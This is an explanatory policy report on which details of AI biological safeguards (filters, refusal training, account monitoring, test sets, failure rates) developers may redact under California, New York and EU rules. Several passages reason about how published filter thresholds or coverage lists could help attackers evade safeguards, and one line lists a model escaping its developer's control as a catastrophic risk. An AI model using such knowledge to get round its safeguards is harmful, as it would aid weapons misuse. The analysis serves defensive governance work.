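# Redacting biological safeguard details in public AI compliance disclosures

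## What must developers disclose about biological safeguards, and to whom?

California and New York have each passed a law requiring companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act, which many of them follow through a voluntary Code of Practice. A detailed account of a company's safeguards may help an attacker get past them, and rival companies can read it too, so both states let developers redact some text before publishing. Readers can tell that something is missing only if the developer marks the redaction.

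How much the public loses from a redaction depends on how much the developer was required to publish and whether a regulator has the full text.

### Frontier models and biological safeguards

A "frontier model" usually means an AI model near the limit of what current systems can do. Legislators in California and New York used computing power as a stand-in for capability. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train (full text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output, and can be adapted to many different tasks, like the models behind well-known chatbots. The calculation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that adjust an existing model, so a developer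 can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that started below it. The final version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definition.

A biological safeguard is a measure that keeps an AI model from helping someone make or release a biological weapon. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it refuses requests such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Input and output filters are separate programs that block user messages and model replies in forbidden categories. Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time, and the developer may suspend someone whose questions are harmless individually but worrying together. Vetted access loosens the other three safeguards for people with a good reason, so a vaccine laboratory that proves its identity can receive answers that the developer withholds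 from everyone else. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists filtering, monitoring, refusal training and phased access as general measures for keeping risk acceptable, with no special version for biology.

Developers usually tie the strength of these safeguards to a capability threshold, a level of skill at which they commit to stronger protection. For biology, a developer might set one threshold where a model could give real help to a person with ordinary scientific training who wants to produce a known agent, and a higher one where it could help specialists devise a new agent. The developer tests each model and adds safeguards if it has reached a threshold. Neither state sets the thresholds, but large developers must describe the ones they use, which may have several tiers. Under the EU's Code, a company must define measurable risk tiers, including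 at least one that its models have not yet reached, and must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed some of what a model can do. A published threshold lets anyone who also knows the test results work out whether the stronger protection should be in place, even if the developer describes the safeguards only vaguely.

### When help with biology counts as a catastrophic risk

Biology has no section of its own in either state law. It comes in through the definition of catastrophic risk, which the two laws share. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, and the kind that matters here is a model giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who makes or releases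 a biological weapon, or a chemical, radiological or nuclear one. (The others are cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.)

A catastrophic risk must meet requirements for both the scale and the kind of incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer of the law, lists these as alternatives, which would make any expert-level help with a weapon a catastrophic risk, regardless of the number of victims. The statutory wording does not support that reading. Neither legislature defined "expert-level", so the developer is the first to judge whether a model's help is good enough to count.

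Under both laws, a model's answer does not create a catastrophic risk if the public can already find the same information, in a "substantially similar form", somewhere other than in a foundation model. This exception covers a model that repeats a passage from a textbook, but a developer cannot claim it just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. It is less clear whether the exception covers a model that gathers scattered public facts, arranges them for a beginner and corrects the beginner's mistakes. Each fact may be public even if no public source offers the same help, and the phrase "substantially similar form" leaves room to argue about whether the separate facts are enough. A developer that reads the exception broadly will find fewer biological risks to assess, and so will have less to publish.

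The EU's AI Act covers biology under "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess a list of risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Which companies the rules cover

The states define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that bear on biological safeguards apply only to large frontier developers. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a company headquartered elsewhere can still be covered, according to the National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*.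 The law exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. A small company whose model falls between the two thresholds must therefore produce a risk assessment under the EU law but has no obligations under the California and New York laws.

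Any company above the European threshold must comply with the Act, but signing the Code is optional. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts wrote the Code, and companies that sign it can demonstrate compliance by following it. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers weapons and other systemic risks. Meta is not on the list and, like any other company that has not signed, must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

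### What the public gets

A large frontier developer in either state must publish a frontier AI framework, a standing document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. Of the ten topics the laws list, the closest to biology are the capability thresholds, the measures the company applies after assessing a model against those thresholds, the review of those measures before release, the use of outside testers, and the risks from models the company uses only in-house. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within thirty days.

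The second public document is the transparency report, due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A smaller company can therefore release a frontier model without publishing anything about biological testing, though it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Both states accept a system card, the technical document that companies commonly issue with a new model, in place of a separate report if it contains the same information.

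Using a model inside the company, or giving outside experts access mainly to test it, does not count as release and so does not require a transparency report.

In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require identical. The lists of topics are the same, but the wording differs slightly. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. New York officials could cite that wording to object to a thin account of safeguards, but nobody has yet tested it.

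California's legislators knew that SB 53 left the level of detail open. A committee analysis for the State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company that writes that it trains its models to refuse dangerous biological requests and filters their output has described its approach, and SB 53 does not specify how much more it must disclose. Much of the sensitive detail may never enter the document, so the developer would not need to redact it.

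European law requires less public disclosure. Signatories of the Code publish only high-level summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only when publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A model can be exempt even from this requirement if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

### What regulators get

Developers must disclose more to regulators than to the public. A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, its complete, unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Before releasing a model, the signatory must also give the AI Office a Model Report, a detailed account of how it identified and analysed the model's risks, what it did to reduce them and what external evaluators contributed.

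Neither California nor New York requires a routine filing that matches the Model Report. Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and, in New York, to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT also collects a registration statement on each large developer's ownership and contacts. Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. They have fifteen days to report in California and seventy-two hours in New York, or twenty-four hours in either state when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because these state filings concern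 internal use and incidents that have already happened, the biological safeguards on publicly available models appear mainly in the public documents, which developers may redact.

### When the rules apply

The European duties came first, and have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. According to the overview at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission's power to enforce them was to begin on 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

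California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), but the final text dates from 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Older commentary may describe the bill that the legislature passed in 2025, which required a "safety and security protocol", applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power and prohibited the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 text replaced all of this with California's scheme. Illinois will add a third state law, SB 315, at the start of 2027, which also requires independent audits,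 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have not changed these dates. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on the subject in July 2026. Neither is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The more direct threat is the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas including risk transparency. One of its two sponsors outlined a revision in November 2026 that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of 2 December 2026,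 according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

None of the three regimes has a redaction rule specific to biology. Both states allow redactions on general grounds, such as trade secrets and public safety. California's clause remains in the current code as the legislature passed it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The Code of Practice also treats biology like any other systemic risk in companies' public summaries. A developer that wants to withhold a detail about a biological safeguard must therefore justify this on the same grounds as for a cybersecurity detail.

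| Regime | Public document | Regulator's document | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI framework; transparency report or system card | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports, to the Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier AI framework; transparency report or system card | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports and a registration statement, to DIGIT | 1 January 2027 |
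| EU, AI Act with Code of Practice | Summaries of the safety framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Unredacted safety framework and full Model Report, to the AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |

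## Which biological details could cause harm if published?

Without a redaction rule for biology, each developer is the first to judge which details are too dangerous to publish. Details differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker and how much outside reviewers need them. The details a developer could publish fall into four kinds.

Hazardous biology means the scientific content of a developer's test questions, the model's answers, and laboratory procedures. Safeguard coverage means the subjects that refusal training and filters apply to. Operating details are the settings and performance of the safeguards, such as the score at which a filter blocks a message, the pattern of use that triggers human review of an account, and how often a filter misses a dangerous request. Results and governance include whether the model reached a capability threshold, who tested it, and its headline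 scores.

### The case for secrecy

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of Bostrom's types matter here, as defined on the Effective Altruism Forum's page on *types of information hazards*. A data hazard is specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed specification. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a potent fact, even one that is already "known".

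Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) applied the concept of information hazards to the life sciences in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* and saw no bright line between safe and dangerous knowledge. How hazardous a fact is depends partly on who might use it. Publishing an easily discovered fact adds little risk if the likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, because they probably know it already or will soon find it. It may add more if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, since many of them could not discover the fact alone. The developer of a public chatbot has to plan for many unskilled users, so "an expert could have worked this out" is a weak reason to publish.

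Lewis and colleagues also suggest asking how much a fact adds to what is already widely available, a test that resembles the state laws' exception for public information. A fact is more dangerous if it is the hardest to discover of those an attacker needs, or if it can substitute for something the attacker lacks. When it is unclear how hazardous a fact is, they recommend caution, because underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information about the size of a hazard is very valuable, which favours publishing safety test results.

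Withholding biological details can also cause harm. Lewis and colleagues describe a team that reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 but withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. As a result, few other groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received strains of the organism, their findings contradicted the team's claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. An AI developer that withholds all of its test questions and answer keys runs a similar risk, because errors in the test can go uncorrected if no outside biologist sees it.

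Late censorship also does harm, because a public dispute over whether to publish something draws attention to it and shows attackers which approaches experts fear most. Lewis and colleagues therefore want scientists to consider the hazard before doing the work, and to disclose hazardous findings in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. One option they mention is verifying who is asking for the information before sharing it.

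### The case against relying on secrecy

Computer security specialists, however, have a slogan that there is no security through obscurity. Cryptographers have long held that a cipher must stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to remain secret. Designs tend to leak eventually, and while a design is hidden, few friendly experts can look for its flaws. By this reasoning, a biological filter is weak if it works only because nobody knows what it filters.

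Peter Swire, an American law professor, examined when the slogan holds in his article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. Announcing it to a mailing list of security researchers, Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasted the slogan with its military opposite, "loose lips sink ships". According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Swire calls the two camps open source and military, and attributes their clashes to different underlying assumptions. His model rates the factors that make secrecy useful as high or low, without numbers. One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy helps the defender a great deal in surveillance, for example.

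Chatbot safeguards differ in how visible they are to users. A user can usually see at once whether the model has refused, so people can learn roughly what a filter covers from ordinary use, whatever the developer publishes. Account monitoring is closer to surveillance, because the user may get no signal until the developer acts. Secrecy therefore protects monitoring rules better than it protects a filter's general subject list.

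In *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, a reply to Swire's article, Byrden (2004) objected that supporters of disclosure do not recommend disclosing "*everything*". Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes hiding information because it would help attackers from hiding it because it would help a company's rivals. Both motives may apply to the same line about a filter, and a reader who sees only a redacted passage cannot tell which one led to the redaction.

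### How the arguments apply to each kind of detail

The case for secrecy is strongest for hazardous biology, because a published procedure could give an unskilled attacker the missing step and cannot be taken back. Publishing a complete test set would help other evaluators, but also rival developers, who could skip the expense of writing their own. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international network of government AI institutes and similar bodies, gives a reason for secrecy unrelated to weapons. Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then no longer predict how they would handle new questions.

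The open-design argument barely applies to hazardous biology. A laboratory procedure is not part of the safeguard, so publishing one does not help anyone build a better filter. But when these details are withheld, outsiders cannot check whether the test questions are hard enough, whether the answer key is right, or whether the tasks resemble the work of making a weapon. A developer can make up for part of this by publishing a redacted sample question and explaining how it wrote and checked the rest. The AAIMES guidance recommends this kind of substitute, including invented examples.

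The risk of describing safeguard coverage depends on how detailed the description is. An attacker learns almost nothing from a statement that a developer filters questions about virology, but the statement helps legitimate virologists understand why the model refuses them and decide whether to apply for vetted access. A full list of the agents and techniques that a filter recognizes is more dangerous. It amounts to a ranking of what the developer's experts fear most, which is an attention hazard, and anything missing from it is a gap in the filter.

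Outsiders are also good at noticing when a filter omits a subject. A biologist who reads that a filter covers viruses and toxins can ask about bacteria, and the developer can then fix the problem. If the developer publishes nothing about coverage, only people with private access can point out such gaps. Publishing the broad subjects and giving the detailed list to a regulator or an outside tester keeps most of the benefit of openness with little added risk.

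Developers have reason to treat the exact settings of their safeguards differently from other operating details. These settings include the score at which a filter blocks a message and the pattern of use that triggers a review, but not the capability thresholds that large developers must publish. Like a cryptographic key, they are of very little use to the public, and an attacker could use them to stay just under the limit. An attacker may be able to estimate a filter's setting from experience, which is not possible with a random key. But a developer can change its settings, so it should not need them to stay secret for years.

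An attacker learns less from a failure rate. A developer that reports what share of dangerous test requests its filter missed shows that the filter is imperfect, which everyone already assumed, without revealing which requests got through. A breakdown by narrow subject would help an attacker more, because it would show where the filter is weakest. Without any failure rate, readers know only that a filter exists and cannot judge whether it works. The overall rate is the operating detail outside reviewers need most, and a developer may also find it the most embarrassing to publish.

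Almost everyone benefits when developers publish their evaluation results and governance arrangements. Governments and researchers learn how quickly the risk is growing, and customers learn what they are buying. Outsiders also need the results to hold developers to their published thresholds. An attacker can also tell from the results which model might be most useful, but this attention hazard is mild because anyone can already try a model that is on public sale.

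Companies in other industries have hidden unfavourable results behind claims of safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes how the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years and how Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Unlike these companies, an AI developer can use information hazards as an excuse for hiding results, so a redaction in the results section deserves more suspicion than one in a sample test question.

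### The H5N1 papers

Biologists have already tried to publish important findings with the dangerous details removed. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60% of those with known infections. That year, two teams altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use as a stand-in for humans in flu studies. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, and the government asked an expert committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review both papers before publication.

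The board first wanted the journals to print the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to an NIH statement of 20 December 2011. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the statement and the board members' own account from *Science*. The members wrote that the board had been unanimous, that the potential harm exceeded the benefits of full publication, and that no one had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before. The board could only advise because it had no legal authority over the journals, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The government said it was working on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

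No channel for sharing the redacted details confidentially existed in February 2012, when the World Health Organization (WHO) brought twenty-two participants to Geneva to discuss the papers. Building one would have required deciding who qualified for access and which organization would run it. That organization would then have had to send the details securely to laboratories in many countries and make sure that the recipients kept them confidential. Some participants also doubted that redaction would hide much, because the methods were not new and knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details.

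The participants agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because the findings were urgently needed for public health. American policy also had no obvious place for a redacted paper. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government's only option between classifying fundamental research and leaving it open was to invoke export controls, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*.

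Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations they described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread between ferrets through the air. They also thought the details could improve the monitoring of flu viruses in animals and people, and that withholding them might damage international cooperation.

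The six dissenters read the same data and called Fouchier's findings "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that existing monitoring systems could soon make much use of the mutations. Both sides agreed that the government had a "critical need" for a way to give sensitive findings to selected researchers and officials. In April, Collins accepted the recommendation to publish (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012), and *Nature* put Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May.

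The reason the board changed its mind is still debatable. The official explanation is that the revised papers and new evidence made the work look less dangerous and more useful. Kawaoka gave a similar reason, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said the government "couldn't make redaction work" because it had no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency was willing to take on the job. Both explanations may be true. Because the papers changed between the two votes, the episode cannot show that the lack of a way to share the details would have reversed the decision on its own.

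Withholding details is easier for AI developers in one respect. Flu laboratories around the world wanted the withheld mutations, but the settings of a biological filter are useful mainly to a small number of regulators, auditors and testers. The WHO participants' other objection applies fully to AI developers, who gain little by removing something that a competent reader can infer from the rest of the page.

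### What reporting standards recommend

Two documents from 2025 give developers specific advice on what to publish about biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote one of them, STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting a chemical or biological benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks). A grader gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. The score measures how well a company reports its test, so a report on a dangerous model or a badly designed test can still earn full marks.

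Under STREAM, biological details that might be too hazardous to publish include detailed information on acquiring weapons, critical steps of an attack, and specific pathogens where the facts are not widely known. A developer may leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and says so in the report. The independent party then adds its own statement about the withheld material. STREAM also avoids asking developers to reveal proprietary methods.

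For each test, a developer must publish at least one sample question and answer, and may redact major parts of them if the reader can still see how complex the task is. The model example from McCaslin and colleagues hides the pathogen, the change to be made and the laboratory steps. It marks these redactions and gives the number of missing steps, their approximate length in words, and the question's difficulty (54th percentile), so an outsider can still judge the test.

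Developers can meet several other criteria while revealing almost nothing sensitive. A developer should say which safeguards were active during a test, since a low score may only mean that the model refused to answer. It should also state in advance, if it can, which score would count as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, so that readers can tell whether it changed the threshold after seeing the result. In one of the invented examples, the developer registers with an outside party that a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, would be strong evidence against the ability.

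The other document, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced AI developers. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page dates it to 18 March 2025. It sorts information into three tiers by audience. The first is for the public. The second is for trusted networks, which may include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. The third is private, for those responsible for protecting the model and, when appropriate, government agencies.

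| Kind of detail | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | Publish one sample question and answer per test, redacted where necessary; give withheld details to an independent party | Publish a redacted sample; share full threat descriptions with trusted networks; keep non-public datasets private |
| Safeguard coverage | Say which safeguards were active during the test | Publish the broad field of biology tested; a developer may say that it excluded a subject such as virology from training |
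| Operating details | No criterion on filter settings or failure rates | Keep specific vulnerabilities private until fixed, or for a set period such as 12 months |
| Results and governance | Publish scores with their uncertainty, the conclusions, what would disprove them and notable disagreements | Publish the overall risk level and main findings; share detailed interpretation with trusted networks |

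Both documents deal mainly with tests of what a model can do. They give much less guidance on safeguards, so a developer deciding whether to publish a filter's failure rate has to reason from general principles.

Evaluators often give a model extra tools or additional training to see what a determined user might get out of it. These methods matter for judging test results, and many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish them in detail. The Forum found too little consensus and put the details in the trusted tier. It suggested publishing the hours of work involved, or general principles such as the use of tools. A reader who knows that the evaluators spent only two hours on the task can discount a reassuring score.

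The Forum also lets some disclosure depend on the test result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the evidence to check the claim and the test has revealed less that could help an attacker. This approach is sensible for handling information hazards, but it leaves the public with the least detail about the most capable models, so people in the trusted network have to do most of the checking for those models. The Forum lists groups that might belong to this network but does not say who admits them or who enforces confidentiality. Those questions were among the reasons redaction failed in Geneva.

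Some developers already share test details privately with government institutes. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed et al. (2025) argue that more detailed public reporting would bring in a wider range of experts, who could suggest better methods. They also used the STREAM checklist to compare three companies' reports from spring 2025, all written before the checklist existed.

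More recent guidance follows the same layered approach. The AAIMES Network makes openness the default and names three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix the problems. It would keep weapons-related datasets and methods for defeating safeguards out of public reports, but describe the test in general terms with enough detail for readers to assess it. In biology, the 2026 paper *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies develop criteria for redaction, as well as secure platforms that give vetted researchers access to sensitive data and record how they use it. The NSABB had asked for this kind of controlled access fourteen years earlier.

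According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), AI agents that operate specialized biological software may have abilities that do not show up when evaluators test the agent and the software separately. A published score for the model alone could therefore understate the risk. A developer can say whether it tested the combination, and name the general class of tools, without publishing anything an attacker could use.

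## What may be redacted under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act?

STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum's tiers are voluntary advice, but a developer that publishes a framework or transparency report under California or New York law must justify each redaction under that state's redaction clause. The two clauses, section 22757.12(f) of California's Business and Professions Code and section 1421(5) of New York's General Business Law, are almost word for word the same.

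The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) allows a developer to make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or "to comply with ...". The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in every published version of the document, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the removed text for five years.

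Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may use the redaction clause in the framework and the transparency report. In a post for the *American University Business Law Review*, Martinez concludes that developers presumably cannot redact the risk summaries they send privately to a state office, because the clause applies only to documents that a developer publishes.

### How much a developer may remove

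The word "necessary" is the only limit on the size of a redaction, and neither legislature defined it. Nobody has to approve a redaction in advance, so the developer decides what is necessary and an attorney general can dispute that decision later. On a strict reading, a redaction is necessary only if no smaller one would serve the purpose. A developer worried about one laboratory step in a sample question could then black out that step but not the paragraph around it. On a looser reading, any redaction that reasonably serves the purpose would qualify, and the developer could black out the whole paragraph.

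California's legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and said it intended "to create more transparency". Both points favour the strict reading. In the text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, legislators declared the same intent but did not instruct courts to interpret the law liberally.

Law firms' summaries can make the clause look looser than it is. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) and Wiley's alert on the New York law, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, both describe a right to redact "to protect" the listed interests and leave out the word "necessary". A developer relying on either summary might think a plausible reason is enough to justify a redaction.

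The clause also applies to content that the laws specifically require. For example, a large developer must describe how it defines its capability thresholds, but it could redact part of that description if it had a ground to do so. Such a ground would be hard to find. A sentence such as "the model can guide a trained scientist through producing a known agent" gives an attacker no instructions, so a developer could hardly argue that public safety required removing it.

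### Which ground fits which biological detail

Public safety is the obvious justification for most biological redactions. It covers hazardous details, such as a laboratory step in a sample question, and plausibly a full list of the agents that a filter recognizes. Neither law sets a minimum level of danger, but redactions must be necessary, and a developer can hardly claim that it needs to remove a fact found in any textbook. The necessity test therefore has a similar effect to the exception for publicly available information in the definition of catastrophic risk.

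The national security ground protects only the United States. For example, a federal agency might help a developer design a biological test based on what the agency knows about a foreign weapons programme. Publishing the design could reveal to the foreign government what American officials know, even if it would not help anyone make a weapon. National security would justify a redaction in that case, while public safety might not. For an ordinary filter setting, the national security ground adds little to the public safety ground. Neither law requires the developer to check with the federal government before claiming national security.

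Cybersecurity is a less certain ground for redaction. It clearly covers the workings of an identity check for vetted access, if an intruder could use them to forge an approval. Whether it covers a biological filter is unclear because neither law defines the term. Elsewhere, both laws use it for protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering. In that sense, a user who uses prompts to get past a model's filter has not breached the developer's cybersecurity, but security engineers commonly call such a bypass a vulnerability. Developers have little reason to rely on cybersecurity to redact filter details because public safety covers the same details.

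Neither law defines "trade secret." A court would presumably use some version of the usual American definition, which covers information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A full set of biological test questions or the examples used to train a filter could qualify, because copying them would save a rival the expense of producing its own. The broad subjects that a filter covers would probably not qualify, because users can discover them by asking the model questions.

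Once a detail qualifies as a trade secret, the clause does not require anyone to weigh the company's interest against the public's need to know. A developer could therefore redact a commercially valuable fact about a weak safeguard even if publishing it would be safe and useful.

The trade secret ground covers only the developer's own secrets. As Martinez notes, developers often license confidential material from other companies and work with outside evaluators under non-disclosure agreements. If an outside laboratory wrote the biological test, the questions may be the laboratory's trade secret, not the developer's. Martinez suggests that the developer could instead use the last ground, arguing that it must redact the questions to comply with federal trade secret law or state law on confidentiality agreements. It is unclear how much text that argument would cover, and a developer may breach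 its contract by redacting too little or face a penalty for redacting too much. Martinez advises companies to rewrite their agreements to specifically permit the safety disclosures the law requires.

Compliance with other law is a simpler ground for redaction when a statute directly prohibits publication, as with classified information that a federal agency has shared for testing. This ground covers only federal and state law, so a duty of confidentiality under European law would not be enough by itself.

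Whether these grounds justify redacting a filter's coverage, a test question or a failure rate depends on how specific the detail is. Public safety can justify removing the full list of agents a filter covers, but none of the grounds easily justifies removing a general statement that the filter covers virology. Public safety also justifies removing the dangerous steps from a test question, and trade secrecy may justify withholding the rest of the test set.

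Redacting a filter's overall failure rate is harder to justify. The public safety ground covers failure rates broken down by narrow subject, but hardly the overall rate. The trade secret argument is also weak. Rivals could use the rate in their marketing, but knowing that a filter misses 5% of dangerous requests would not be enough to help them build a better one. Embarrassment is not a ground under either law. However, a developer can usually leave the overall rate out of the document in the first place.

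### What the notice must contain

The duty to describe a redaction's "character and justification" means that readers should learn what kind of information is missing and why. A notice on a sample test question might read, "We removed two laboratory steps because they could help someone make a weapon." Neither law requires black bars, a count of the missing words, or a notice where the text was removed. One general notice at the end of a long system card might be enough.

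The developer may describe a redaction in less detail if a full description would cause the harm the redaction is meant to prevent. For instance, naming the one group of biological agents that a filter does not recognize would show attackers the gap. The developer could instead write that it had removed "details of the filter's coverage". This exception should rarely justify saying nothing, because a company can nearly always name the general kind of information without revealing it, especially if the reason for the redaction is commercial.

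A proper notice would also help readers tell whether a developer redacted a passage to hide it from attackers or from competitors, a problem that Swire's work raised. The developer must now give its reason, but the clause does not stop it from giving several for the same passage. If it cites "trade secrets and public safety," readers still cannot tell.

The five-year rule covers the text that the developer removed. Neither law specifies when the five years begin, though the date of publication is the obvious choice. The laws also don't require the developer to give the text to anyone during that time, but this doesn't settle whether officials can obtain it.

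### "Approaches" and "in detail"

A developer needs the redaction clause only for details it would otherwise have to publish. New York may require more of these details than California, because a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it.

Suppose a framework's only sentence on biological safeguards is "We apply input and output filters to models that reach our biological threshold." In California, that sentence probably describes an approach to reducing the risk. A New York official could object that it contains no detail, and ask what, in general terms, the filters check, who reviews the accounts they flag and what happens when a filter misses something. The word "handles" also suggests current practice, while a company can "approach" a subject with little more than principles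 and plans. Even in New York, a useful answer would not need to include the exact score at which a filter blocks a message.

New York's legislators copied most of California's text, including the ten topics, but changed this phrase, which is one reason to think the new wording matters. Courts generally try to give effect to every word in a statute, and "in detail" would have no effect if a one-line description were enough.

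The RAISE Act's history is a reason to read its framework requirement the same way as California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, she complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm says the 2026 amendments address her concerns by aligning the act with California's law. Two other law firms describe the requirements similarly. Wiley reports that New York "uses the same language" for frameworks, and Davis Polk uses California's verb, "approaches", to describe the New York duty. Developers who follow this advice may see no reason to write a fuller framework for New York.

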